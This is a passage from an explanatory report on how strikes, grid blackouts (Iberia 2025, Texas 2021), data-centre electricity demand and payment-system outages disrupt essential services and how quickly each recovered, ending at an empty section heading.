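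In the 2002 case, employers locked workers out of the ports during a dispute over who would benefit from new technology. Factories waiting for parts were affected as they would have been by a strike, but it would be misleading to blame the lost deliveries only on workers who opposed the technology.

Automation was also an obstacle in talks at East and Gulf Coast ports in 2024. The International Longshoremen's Association broke off negotiations in June because of an automated gate in Mobile, Alabama, which it said processed lorries without union labour. Pay was another major issue when about 45,000 dockworkers went on strike on 1 October. They returned to work after three days, when employers offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years.

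That agreement left automation unresolved until January 2025, when the two sides reached a deal just before their contract extension ran out. The new contract kept a ban on full automation but allowed some new equipment, with job guarantees for workers. Many importers knew the contract deadline and had brought in goods early, which limited the harm from the short strike. Shoppers still rushed to buy toilet paper in October, although most of what Americans use is made in the United States.

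Workers have the most leverage when an employer plans to replace them but still can't operate without them. A utility that announced plans to automate its control room could therefore provoke a walkout years before the software was ready. Keeping the plans secret is also risky, because operators who discovered them later might have even less reason to cooperate. A settlement with job guarantees delays the savings from automation, but it can also keep experienced staff while the new system is tested.

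### When strikers do not come back

Most strikes give little evidence about rebuilding a workforce because the strikers return. The US air traffic controllers' strike of 1981 is an exception. About 13,000 controllers stopped work on 3 August in a dispute over pay and hours. President Ronald Reagan gave them 48 hours to return, then dismissed the more than 11,000 who did not, around two-thirds of the controller workforce.

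The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, kept planes flying by using supervisors, controllers who had not joined the strike and military controllers. Airlines ran about half of their scheduled flights at first and roughly three-quarters within a few weeks. The FAA could protect safety by limiting how many planes entered busy airspace at once. A waterworks has less freedom to reduce its work, because it can ask households to use less water but must still treat all the water they drink.

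Some of the replacements filled the gap only temporarily. Supervisors could work as controllers because they had done the job before, but this left them less time to supervise and train others. Military controllers eventually had to return to their own posts.

The FAA had plenty of applicants for the vacant jobs but struggled to train them. Training took about three years for many positions, and experienced controllers had to supervise trainees at work. The agency expected to restore staffing within two years, but recovery took closer to ten. The shortage of trainers was the same kind of bottleneck as in Levy Yeyati's retraining model.

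The FAA also hoped that technology would reduce its need for controllers, and their absence made automation more attractive. In early 1982 it published a plan to modernise the system with more automation. But the controllers' absence did not make automation easier to build. A central part of the plan, the Advanced Automation System, ran years late and far over budget, and the FAA cancelled much of it in 1994.

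Rehiring the dismissed controllers would have been quicker than training new ones, at least in the first few years, but the government barred them from returning to the FAA until 1993. By then many had other careers or would have needed extensive retraining. Because the FAA had hired so many replacements at about the same time, many became eligible to retire together in the 2000s, and the agency had to train another wave of recruits more than twenty years after the strike.

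## What grid failures showed, and the load that data centres add

In a blackout, unlike a strike, staff are at work but most of their equipment has no power. Spain and Portugal lost their whole mainland grid in April 2025, and Texas came within minutes of losing its own in February 2021. Some services stopped immediately, others lasted for hours on batteries or generators, and some of the backups failed. AI played no part in either failure, but data centres are now adding demand faster than utilities can build the capacity to supply it.

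### Balance, voltage and restarting from nothing

A grid stores very little electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Operators judge the balance by the frequency of the alternating current, which is normally 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators, which turn in step, slow down and the frequency falls. Operators then call on reserves. If those aren't enough, operators or their automatic systems cut off some customers to keep the power on for the rest, which engineers call load shedding.

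Voltage, roughly the pressure that pushes current through the lines, varies from place to place, so it needs separate attention. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment connected to it without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring voltage down. If voltage rises too far, protective relays disconnect generators to prevent damage.

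Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, operators have to perform a black start, beginning with the few plants that can start on their own, usually hydroelectric ones, or with power imported from a neighbouring country. Each source feeds a small island of the network. Operators add generators and customers to it a little at a time, since a sudden jump in demand could black it out again. When the islands are stable enough, operators join them.

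### How high voltage brought down the Iberian grid

The collapse took less than 90 seconds. The times in this table come from the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises it.

| Time on 28 April 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid twice. Operators calm it by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises voltage |
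| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and voltage climbs |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
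| 12:33:21 to 12:33:24 | The remaining links to France disconnect and the grid collapses |

Each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that were still running. Spanish renewable plants had to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage was. Albustami and Taha (2026), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the relationship, here for a plant with a power factor of 0.98:

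`Q = P × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 0.203 × P`

When the plants cut their output by 500 MW, they also stopped absorbing about 100 units of reactive power, just as voltage was rising. The Granada plants had been absorbing another 165 units when they disconnected. Losing this absorption raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them too.

The renewable plants had been technically able to respond to voltage for years. According to the Spanish government's inquiry, which La Moncloa published in June 2025, the rules neither required nor allowed them to do so. The regulations had not kept up with the equipment, a kind of delay that Liu calls institutional lag.

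Other defences were too slow. About 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had switched some reactors off minutes earlier, when voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. Albustami and Taha note that the panel concluded manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. After the power swings, the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had also called up an extra power station in the south to control voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed within minutes.

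A safeguard against one kind of failure can be useless or harmful in another. The automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not save the grid, because it was built for a shortage of generation and the problem was high voltage. La Moncloa's inquiry concluded that cutting off customers may have made things worse by leaving the lines more lightly loaded.

Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, which was everything their mainland grids were supplying.

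### What stopped, and for how long

*Portugal and Spain blackout and its recovery* (Beck Peccoz, 2025) recounts that trains, metros, lifts, traffic lights and electronic payments stopped immediately when the power failed. CaixaBank Research's *The economic impact of the blackout in detail* estimated that household spending in Spain fell by 34 per cent that day. Mobile data kept working for about two hours and phone calls for about four.

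The blackout affected 1,879 trains in Spain, according to Adif's *Impact of the blackout on the Spanish railway system*. Adif, which runs the country's railway network, kept its control centres open on batteries and generators, so staff could find the trains even though they couldn't move them. Most passengers on conventional lines walked out, but most on high-speed lines had to wait for rescue. Adif sent out 13 locomotives that did not need power from overhead lines, but 135 trains were still stranded in unusual places at half past one in the morning. More than 12,000 people spent the night in stations.

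The railway took longer to recover than the grid it depended on, because the trains and their drivers were in the wrong places. Power had returned to almost everyone by seven the next morning. High-speed trains were back on their normal timetable by noon, but some technical faults lasted until 5 May.

Mobile networks failed more gradually, and how long each one lasted depended mainly on its batteries. Portuguese base stations have between two and eight hours of battery, with diesel generators at critical sites, according to INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula*. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, used signals from customers' phones to compare four Portuguese operators:

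| Operator | Largest share of customers with no service | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| DIGI | More than 90 per cent | Within four hours, and for more than a day |
| Vodafone | Almost 70 per cent | After about eight hours; below 5 per cent by midnight |
| NOS | Nearly 30 per cent | Peaked early and stayed there until power returned |
| MEO | Just over 16 per cent | After six to eight hours |

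All four had tried to save power, for instance by turning off 5G, while people without home internet were switching to their phones. MEO did best because it had large batteries at many sites. On Vodafone's network, Kehoe saw a further drop each time a group of batteries ran out. DIGI's long outage was probably due to a failure in the core of its network, which larger batteries at its masts would not have prevented.

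Generators that were running low were hard to refuel. Filling stations had no power for their pumps, and the roads were jammed because the traffic lights were off. Beck Peccoz counts logistics as the key factor.

The Internet Society reported that internet traffic to core infrastructure fell by as much as 70 per cent during the blackout but did not stop. Shortly afterwards, a separate power failure inside one large data centre disrupted global routing more than the blackout had.

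The records for water are less exact. Bluefield Research's *Spain's Blackouts Strain Water Utilities* (2025) describes interruptions and losses of pressure in cities and rural areas, and recovery times that varied with the backup equipment. Power Technology reported that hospitals in Madrid and Catalonia treated critical patients on generator power and suspended routine work. In Portugal, Goiana-da-Silva (2025) found that hospitals and health centres lost power and the digital systems that staff used for patient care, and patient records can remain inaccessible even when a generator keeps ventilators running.

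People cared more about other services than about those that stopped first. In CIS's *Encuesta flash sobre el apagón eléctrico del 28 de abril* (2025), a survey by Spain's public polling institute, 62 per cent of respondents put the lack of electricity at home among the two worst effects, and 56 per cent named telephones. Only 10 per cent named card payments and 7 per cent public transport. The answers would probably have differed after three days without power, when households had run out of cash and food.

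### A restart that needed people on the road

Spain received power from France eleven minutes after the collapse, and from Morocco twenty minutes later. The first customers, around the border town of Irun, had electricity again after 34 minutes. By 22:30, about ten hours after the collapse, almost half of Spain's demand was back, and by 07:00, 99.95 per cent was. Portugal finished restoring its grid at 00:22 Spanish time.

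Spain would have needed much longer to restore power without its neighbours. La Moncloa's inquiry found that several hydroelectric plants that were supposed to start on their own could not do so reliably, and joined the grid only after power arrived from elsewhere. Attempts to build islands, sections of the grid that run independently, failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other regions. González (2026), in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*, reports that some plants named in the restart plans were unavailable on the day, and that no one had ever tested the whole procedure. The regulator, the CNMC, still called the recovery swift and effective.

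Distribution companies normally switch substations on and off remotely, but in some places the remote controls did not work even after power had reached the substation. The companies had to send crews to do the switching by hand. Phone networks were failing at the same time, which made it harder for control rooms to reach those crews.

Remote control lets a company run its substations with fewer field staff, which does customers no harm on an ordinary day. On 28 April the companies needed people who could drive to a substation and knew how to operate it. A company that had cut those crews would have taken longer to recover from the same blackout. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests at least every three years and 24 hours of backup for the voice links between grid operators and key power stations.

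### Arguments over blame

The expert panel found no single cause and did not assign liability, which ENTSO-E's slides leave to national authorities. The Spanish government's inquiry found no evidence of a cyberattack and faulted several parties. Red Eléctrica had fewer power stations ready to control voltage than in previous weeks, and had not replaced one that dropped out the evening before. Stations it paid to control voltage absorbed less reactive power than it expected, and some plants may have disconnected sooner than they should have.

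The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. Their association says the company ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional generation, despite earlier warnings about voltage (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026). The CNMC has opened about fifty cases and expects to close them by March 2027, leaving Red Eléctrica's until last (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists only three cases in the most serious category, against Red Eléctrica's parent company Redeia, the utility Iberdrola and a company called ANAT. The first fines the CNMC has proposed are for minor breaches, with a limit of €600,000 (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026).

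The grid failed in 90 seconds, engineers restored it within a day, and regulators will need almost two years to decide who broke the rules. Spain also missed the 5 January 2026 deadline to send the European Commission a new plan for electricity emergencies, and had still not sent one when the Commission took action against it in October, according to El Español's *Bruselas expedienta a España por carecer de un plan de preparación* (2026).

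### Texas, February 2021

The Texas failure lasted for days and killed far more people. A severe cold spell froze gas wells, pipelines and power stations in a state that heats many of its homes with electricity. Most of Texas has its own grid, with only weak links to its neighbours, so it could not import much power.

During the crisis, gas and electricity shortages made each other worse. Gas production fell as equipment froze, so some power stations ran short of fuel. The grid operator, ERCOT, then ordered utilities to cut off customers. Some of those customers were gas producers, processing plants and pipeline compressors, which stopped when they lost power, leaving even less gas for the power stations. In the order-of-failure formula, gas and electricity would each be an essential input to the other.

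Utilities tried to keep the power on for critical customers such as hospitals, but many gas companies had never filed the paperwork to be classed as critical. Some had even joined a scheme that paid them to use less electricity in an emergency. Texas could have protected these companies' sites at almost no cost if someone had asked in advance which ones the power stations depended on.

The loop made the shortage worse but did not start it, since gas production was already falling before ERCOT ordered any blackouts. In November 2021, FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, published a joint inquiry. They attributed about 43 per cent of the lost gas production to freezing and bad weather, and about 21 per cent to power losses at gas facilities. Fallen lines, rather than ERCOT's orders, caused some of those power losses. Freezing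 caused 44 per cent of power station failures, and fuel problems caused 31 per cent.

At the worst point, ERCOT had 20,000 MW of customer demand disconnected. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. ERCOT had intended the blackouts to rotate between neighbourhoods, but the shortage was so large that many utilities had no other customers they could disconnect instead. People on the same circuit as a hospital kept their power, while others had none for days.

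Early on 15 February the grid nearly collapsed. Its frequency stayed below 59.4 cycles a second for four minutes and 23 seconds. After nine minutes below that level, relays would have started to disconnect many of the remaining power stations, and ERCOT would have faced a black start, which means restarting the grid from a total shutdown. The cold also affected the equipment needed for that. The Wall Street Journal later found that nine of the state's thirteen main black-start generators had trouble at some point during the freeze. ERCOT's chief executive said a total collapse could have left people without power for weeks.

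The state health department counted 246 deaths, about two-thirds of them from exposure to the cold. BuzzFeed News compared deaths that week with the number expected and estimated that the storm killed around 700 people. The official figure depends on doctors and coroners linking each death to the storm, so it is probably too low.

More than 14 million Texans had their water supply disrupted when treatment plants lost power and burst pipes in unheated buildings lowered pressure in the system. The burst pipes make it hard to tell how long the waterworks would have lasted in a blackout without a freeze. Still, power did not return in Texas before most water systems were in serious trouble, as it did in Iberia.

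Since the 2021 winter storm, Texas has required power stations and important gas facilities to prepare for cold weather, and has mapped which gas sites the power stations depend on. ERCOT got through the storms of December 2022 and January 2024 without ordering blackouts, though neither lasted as long as the 2021 storm.

### Data centres and a shrinking margin

A company can build a data centre in two or three years. New transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). For years that difference mattered little because electricity demand in rich countries was barely growing, but AI has changed this. In April 2025 the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. That would still be less than 3 per cent of world demand, but data centres cluster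 in a few places.

In its long-term assessment of January 2026, NERC expected summer peak demand in North America to rise by 224,000 MW over ten years, 69 per cent more than the rise it had forecast a year earlier. The increase is about seven times what Spain and Portugal were using when their grid collapsed. Data centres accounted for most of it. NERC warned that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses could have trouble supplying enough power.

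A grid's main protection against shortages is its reserve margin, the amount by which its capacity exceeds the expected peak. A grid with 120,000 MW of capacity and a peak of 100,000 MW has a margin of 20 per cent. If the peak grows by 4,000 MW each year and utilities add only 1,000 MW of capacity each year, the margin falls below 10 per cent after three years. Customers would notice nothing unless there was a heatwave or several power stations broke down together.

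The eastern US grid operator PJM failed to secure enough capacity for the year beginning in June 2027 at its December 2025 auction. It fell 6,623 MW short of what it needed, leaving a reserve margin of 14.8 per cent against a target of 20. PJM attributed nearly all of the growth in forecast demand since its previous auction to data centres. The price reached PJM's cap, more than eleven times the price for 2024–25. The shortfall leaves a smaller buffer than PJM's own engineers think is safe, but blackouts will not necessarily follow in 2027, because the target allows for a shortage only about once in ten years and PJM can still find more capacity.

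The forecasts may be too high. Developers often ask several utilities for a connection and build at only one site, so the same data centre can appear in more than one forecast. In late 2025, the consultancy Grid Strategies found that utilities expected roughly 25,000 MW more data-centre load by 2030 than market analysts did. Overbuilding would leave households paying for power lines that no one needs. But a transmission line takes more than two years to build, so a utility that waits until it is sure of the demand risks building too late.

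Utilities that decide to build have to wait for equipment. The IEA reported in 2025 that large power transformers could take up to four years to arrive, and that waiting times had almost doubled since 2021. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for power transformers at 128 weeks. Gas turbine manufacturers also have several years of orders to fill. These delays affect repairs too. A utility that loses a large transformer in a storm and has no spare has to order from the same factories as data-centre developers, so it now takes longer to recover even if its own network hasn't changed.

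Connecting to the grid is also slow. In its *Electricity 2026* report, the IEA counted more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects waiting in grid queues worldwide, including power plants, batteries and large customers. In northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, the utility Dominion said in 2024 that the largest new ones might wait up to seven years for a connection.

**Electricians** are scarce for similar reasons. Building data centres requires electricians, and so does building the substations and power lines that supply them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of electricians to grow by about 9 per cent between 2024 and 2034, three times as fast as employment overall, with around 81,000 openings a year. An apprenticeship usually takes four or five years. In the IEA's 2025 survey of energy employment, more than half of companies reported serious difficulty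 hiring, and in advanced economies the grid workforce had 1.4 workers close to retirement for every young recruit.

A data-centre developer in a hurry can usually outbid a public utility for experienced staff, because a regulator has to approve the utility's spending. The utility may then lose staff to a customer whose connection is adding to their work.

### The day 1,500 megawatts left the grid in Virginia

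Data centres can also disturb a grid by disconnecting suddenly. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. The failure and repeated automatic attempts to restore the line caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. About 1,500 MW of data-centre load then dropped off the grid almost simultaneously, although the utility had disconnected none of it.

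The data centres' own protection systems had disconnected them from the grid. A data centre's batteries take over during a voltage dip, and it normally returns to grid power when the dip ends. NERC's review found that some systems counted the dips and, after three within a minute, switched the building to its backup generators until someone reconnected it by hand. Each owner had a good reason to protect its servers this way. But about sixty data centres reacted to the same fault, many with similar settings, so this was a common-mode failure.

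The grid suddenly had more generation than it needed. Frequency rose slightly, voltage rose to about 7 per cent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. No one else lost power. The eastern US grid is so large that it could absorb a loss of 1,500 MW of demand without much trouble. By comparison, the Iberian grid lost about 2,500 MW of generation in 78 seconds. Losing demand also tends to raise voltage, so a much larger loss like Virginia's could disconnect generators, as high voltage did in Spain.

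NERC published its review in January 2025, six months after the event. That September it sent utilities an alert that recommended better models of data centres and clear rules on when they may disconnect. Utilities had to reply but did not have to adopt the advice. NERC's standards applied to companies that generate electricity or run the grid, not to customers such as data centres, so it could still only make recommendations. Meanwhile, the data centre industry was planning single campuses that would use more than 1,000 MW.

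Texas went further with a June 2025 law covering new customers that use 75 MW or more. In an emergency, ERCOT can require these customers to reduce their use or switch to their own generators before it cuts power to homes. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked FERC to write national rules for connecting large customers.

### Can data centres help the grid?

The backup systems that caused the trouble in Virginia could be useful if grid operators controlled when they switched on. Grids are built to meet demand on a few very hot or cold days, and have spare capacity for most of the year. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) that US grids could take on 76,000 MW of new load without new power stations if the new customers cut their use by an average of 0.25 per cent over the year, equivalent to switching off completely for about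 22 hours. The typical cut would last less than two hours and usually be partial.

Some evidence suggests that data centres can do this. In a trial in Phoenix in 2025, the company Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by a quarter for three hours during peak demand. It slowed or paused work that could wait and left urgent work alone. During a winter storm in January 2026, the US Department of Energy authorised grid operators including ERCOT and PJM to call on backup generators at data centres as a last resort. The same month, PJM's board proposed that new data centres should either bring their own power supply or accept power cuts before other customers when supplies run short.

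The Duke estimate leaves out the limits of local power lines, so it overstates how much load a crowded area such as northern Virginia could take. A cluster of 256 chips is also tiny compared with a modern data centre. Owners have reason to resist, because AI chips are expensive to leave idle and customers may not tolerate a slowdown at the busiest time of day. Even so, cutting power use for a few dozen hours a year is a small concession if it lets a data centre connect several years sooner, and flexible use looks like the quickest way to rebuild some of the lost margin.

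On-site power is a less certain remedy. A data centre with its own gas turbines draws less from the grid and might even supply power to it during a shortage. But it has to buy turbines from the same manufacturers as the utilities and hire electricians from the same workforce. In a freeze like the one in Texas, it would also compete with power stations for gas.

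## What payment outages showed

A Spanish card processor's minute-by-minute records from the Iberian blackout of April 2025 show that many shops stopped taking payments almost at once, while the systems that move money between banks kept running. Outages caused by faults at a telecom company, a processor or a central bank had different effects.

### Where payments stopped in Spain

Cremades, Esandi and Pérez of the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, found in *The impact of the 28 April 2025 blackout on Spain's payment systems* (2025) that card transactions were about 55 per cent lower on the day of the blackout than on 7 April, another Monday. They chose 7 April to avoid the distortions of Easter week, and activity on the two mornings was very similar until the power failed. Their card data came from Redsys, one of Spain's two main card processors, which pass payment requests between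 shops and banks.

Electronic payments failed for many shoppers during the blackout, but not for the country as a whole, so the statement in *How do we pay when the power goes out?* (González Constán, 2026) that they "simply stopped working" is too broad. Card payments between noon and midnight still came to €340 million, compared with €757 million on 7 April. The fall during the blackout itself was probably steeper, because some of the €340 million was spent in the half hour before it began or in the evening, when power was returning.

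| Layer | What happened on 28 April | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Many small shops closed when their tills and scales lost power | Usually none in small shops; generators in many large ones |
| Card terminal | Seldom the cause of a lost sale | Battery lasts about 24 hours in use, 72 on standby |
| Cash machine | Most stopped working | Usually 10 to 20 minutes, to shut down safely |
| Telecom link | Failed in many areas, in some until two hours after power returned | Varied by place and company |
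| Banks and card processors | Internal systems kept working | Their own power supplies |
| Clearing | Kept working, with some delays | Duplicate systems |
| Settlement | Worked normally | Computers in Germany and Italy, outside the blackout |

At small retailers, the number of payments fell by more than 80 per cent at the worst moments. Large retailers did almost normal business in the early afternoon. They were more likely to have generators, and some could approve chip-and-PIN payments without a network connection. A few served customers whose usual shops had closed. Large retailers' sales dropped later in the day, but Cremades and colleagues think this was due more to fewer shoppers or early closing than to payment faults.

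The sector figures follow the same pattern. Card payments fell in value by 35 per cent at large food and retail chains, 62 per cent at restaurants and 73 per cent at railways. When trains can't run, railways sell few tickets even if their payment systems work.

The main weakness of transaction records is that they count only completed payments, so a refused card and a closed shop look the same. The 55 per cent fall therefore measures lost trade as well as failed payments. Cremades and colleagues also had no regional breakdown and no data from power or telecom companies, so they couldn't match the falls to local outages.

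Telecom failures had the clearest effect on Bizum, a service Spaniards use to send each other money by phone, where traffic fell by more than 75 per cent. Banks' apps and the national clearing system were still running, but customers' phones couldn't reach them. Late in the afternoon, the clearing system's main and alternative telecom suppliers had problems at the same time, which disrupted instant transfers within the clearing system too.

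The number of ordinary bank transfers did not drop significantly. Spain clears them in six batches a day, so most don't depend on a phone connection at a particular minute. An employer who had already sent the month's wages to the bank would probably not have noticed a problem.

The earlier example of linked services assumed that card payments had a single battery lasting 8 hours. In Spain, backup power ranged from none in a corner shop to at least a day in the card terminal on its counter. Because the shop itself had no backup power, a longer-lasting terminal would have made little difference.

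People who already had cash could still use it, but getting more was difficult. Fewer than 4 per cent of Spain's cash machines have an alternative power source. According to González Constán, some machines ran out of banknotes while others had plenty but no power or network connection. Banks and cash carriers restocked the machines over the next two days, collecting 15 per cent more cash from the Banco de España than on the same days in 2024.

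### Why BBVA measured a smaller fall

In *28A*, the bank BBVA's study of its own customers during the same blackout, Carta and Moreno Azofra (2025) found smaller falls for all three ways of paying.

| | Cremades and colleagues | Carta and Moreno Azofra |
|---|---|---|
| Card payments, 28 April | −55% | −41% |
| Bizum, 28 April | −75% | −44% |
| Cash withdrawals, 28 April | −34% | −25% |
| Card payments, 29 April | +9% | +14% |
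| Card payments, 30 April | +33% | +37% |

Part of the difference is probably due to the hours covered. The Banco de España's euro figures start at noon, whereas BBVA appears to count the whole day, including a normal morning. If, for example, people usually do 30 per cent of their card spending before noon, a 55 per cent fall after noon would reduce the day's total by 38.5 per cent, which is close to BBVA's figure. However, Cremades and colleagues also report a 55 per cent fall in the number of transactions, without saying clearly which hours it covers.

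The studies also used different baselines. BBVA Research's *The blackout in real time* (2025) compared spending with an average non-holiday Monday in April 2024. If card spending had grown by 5 per cent since then, a fall of 41 per cent from the 2024 level would be a fall of about 44 per cent from what people would otherwise have spent. The samples differed too. BBVA followed customers who lived in the affected provinces, while Redsys recorded payments by customers of many banks.

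Unlike the Banco de España, BBVA had a comparison group, its customers in the Balearic and Canary Islands, Ceuta and Melilla, who kept their power. Their card spending was still 7 per cent below the baseline. Carta and Moreno Azofra attribute part of this shortfall to digital services that depended on the mainland. Any part unrelated to the blackout should be subtracted from the 41 per cent, which could reduce it to as little as 34 per cent.

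Both studies found that card spending was above normal the next day and about a third above normal the day after, 30 April. Cremades and colleagues concluded that this did not fully make up for the lost card payments. In BBVA's data, the two increases add up to more than the fall, which would mean a full recovery if the three days normally have similar sales. But 30 April was the day before a public holiday, when people might have shopped more anyway. Some purchases were permanently lost, such as meals in restaurants that had closed.

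Cash withdrawals rebounded much more strongly. The Banco de España put them 114 per cent above normal on 29 April and 105 per cent above normal on 30 April. People were replacing cash they had spent, and some were probably preparing for another blackout.

### The day euro settlement stopped

On 27 February 2025 the euro area's central settlement systems failed, while shops still had power and working card terminals. The European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks run these systems: T2, which settles payments between banks, and T2S, which settles trades in securities such as shares and bonds. T2S went down at 08:07 and T2 at 10:15, according to *On the treatment of settlement fails* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator. Settlement resumed at about 18:00, so T2S was down for about ten hours and T2 for nearly eight. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report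 2025* instead gives about ten hours for T2 and nearly eight for T2S, which does not fit ESMA's times.

A piece of storage hardware had failed together with the mechanism that should have taken over from it, but the ECB's technicians first suspected the database. If they had been right, switching to the backup site would have copied the error there, so staff delayed the switch while they checked transactions. They identified the real fault only in the afternoon, according to Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). The switch began shortly before 16:00 and took about 75 minutes. Most of the outage was therefore spent on diagnosis, which depends heavily on engineers who know the system.

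At 11:30, crisis managers opened an emergency channel for the most critical payments. Banks had to submit each one by hand, and only a few dozen went through. T2 settles about 431,000 payments on an average day, so the channel handled roughly one in ten thousand of the usual daily volume. It could protect urgent payments between financial firms but not replace T2 for everyone else.

The outage reached ordinary people because T2 handles customer payments as well as large transfers between banks. The ECB reports that 65 per cent of T2 payments are on behalf of customers, and that half of all payments are for less than €6,770. More than 15,000 Greeks, mostly elderly and poor, received welfare payments late, and many people in Austria received their salaries and pensions late. Central bank staff worked through the night to clear most of the queued payments. ESMA found that securities trades continued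 to fail the next day because information and money had arrived late.

The ECB had already overhauled its settlement system and crisis management after an outage in 2020. The earlier system failed for around 11 hours on 23 October that year, according to Central Banking's *Eurozone's RTGS system suffers major outage*. The backup did not start then either, and delays to some payments continued into Monday morning, as Finextra's *Target2 experiences total system failure, Sepa payments delayed* reported. After the 2025 outage, the ECB drew up another 20 actions and had completed most of them by the end of the year.

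Several later faults came from software updates. Körner's *Operational matters* (2026) explains that T2 slowed down for almost five hours on 24 November 2025 after an update to make its activity logs easier to read used too much computing capacity. A different update caused outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026, according to Reuters' *ECB payment system suffers second outage in a week* (2026). The July outage lasted about 40 minutes in the early hours and delayed some payments at the start of the business day.

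Outages of this kind appear to be getting more common. Central Banking's *Number of unplanned outages in RTGS systems doubles* reports that central banks had an average of 2.2 unplanned outages in their main settlement systems over the past year, up from one the year before. Only 38 central banks answered, so a few banks with many outages could have raised the average. Most such faults are short. MLex's *BOE reports five disruptions to its high-value payments system RTGS* (2025) notes that the Bank of England typically resolved its disruptions within an hour. One resulted from an expired digital certificate, which a routine check could have caught.

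### Rogers and BridgePay

A network failure at Rogers, a telecom company with more than 12 million customers, stopped debit payments across Canada on 8 July 2022. Early that day, staff updating the company's core network removed a filter that limited the traffic reaching its main routers. The traffic overwhelmed the routers, and mobile service, internet access and emergency calls failed. Interac, the network behind Canadian debit cards, relied on Rogers, so its debit service and electronic transfers failed too.

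Many shops could take only cash or credit cards that day. Credit cards use different networks, so they still worked where the shop had another internet provider. Some cash machines also failed, which made cash harder to get. Most services returned after about a day.

Rogers took around 14 hours to find the cause of the outage. Its engineers normally managed the network over the network itself, so the outage cut them off from the equipment they needed to inspect, and some could not phone each other. Within days, Interac said it would add another telecom supplier.

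Debit payments failed across Canada because they all depended on one company. Even a shop with two internet lines couldn't take debit cards, because Interac itself had lost its connection. In Spain, telecom links failed in different places and for different lengths of time, and a shop with a second provider sometimes stayed connected.

In February 2026, ransomware, which locks a company's data or systems until it pays the attackers, disabled the US payment processor BridgePay Network Solutions. Tronco (2026), in *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*, reports that some merchants and local governments could accept only cash. The damage was limited to BridgePay's clients. Tronco doesn't say how long the outage lasted, so its recovery time can't be compared with those of the other outages. Recovery from ransomware can be slow even when backups exist,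 because engineers have to make sure the attackers are gone before they reconnect anything.

A bank's systems can fail separately from those of its processor and telecom supplier, as JPMorgan Chase's did in the outages of November 2026. The bank's customers then lose access to their money, but most other people can still pay.

### A survey of 25 central banks

On 1 December 2026, OMFIF, a think tank that studies central banking, and the security technology company Giesecke+Devrient published a survey of 25 central banks. Tronco reports that more than 70 per cent considered a 24-hour outage at their country's largest payment provider a critical or significant threat to financial stability. Offline payments were unavailable or limited in 92 per cent of cases. About half of those had limited offline payments and half had none, according to Chlup's *Centrální banky se bojí kyberútoků na platební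 systémy*.

Payments were also concentrated in a few companies. In 57 per cent of the countries, the three largest providers handled three-quarters of transactions, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Digitales Zentralbankgeld* (2026). An outage at one of them would affect a large share of shoppers at once, as the Rogers failure did.

The answers on offline payments are fairly strong evidence, since central bankers should know what exists in their own country. They also fit a 2024 note, cited by Tronco, in which Federal Reserve staff found no fully offline digital payment systems in operation. Some Spanish shops accepted cards offline during the blackout, but their terminals had to connect later to complete the payments, so these payments were not fully offline in the Fed's sense.

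Most of the officials have never experienced a 24-hour outage, but their opinions are informed because central banks oversee payment companies and see their emergency plans. The question was about financial stability, which concerns banks and markets, and an outage could leave people unable to buy food without threatening a bank. Because the question specified 24 hours, the answers also can't show whether officials would be almost as worried about a 12-hour outage, or much more worried about a three-day one.

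With 25 respondents, each central bank accounts for four percentage points. The share that wanted governments or central banks to act on offline payments was 71 per cent, which is not possible with 25 replies but would fit 17 out of 24, so some questions had fewer answers.

Giesecke+Devrient also has a commercial interest in the subject. In its *Report by G+D and OMFIF* (2025), the company urged central banks to issue digital currencies. It has an agreement with the ECB to supply the offline part of a possible digital euro, according to OMFIF's *Offline solutions are integral to the future of digital money*. This interest may have influenced which questions the central banks were asked, though it doesn't make their answers wrong.

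### When late payments become missed wages

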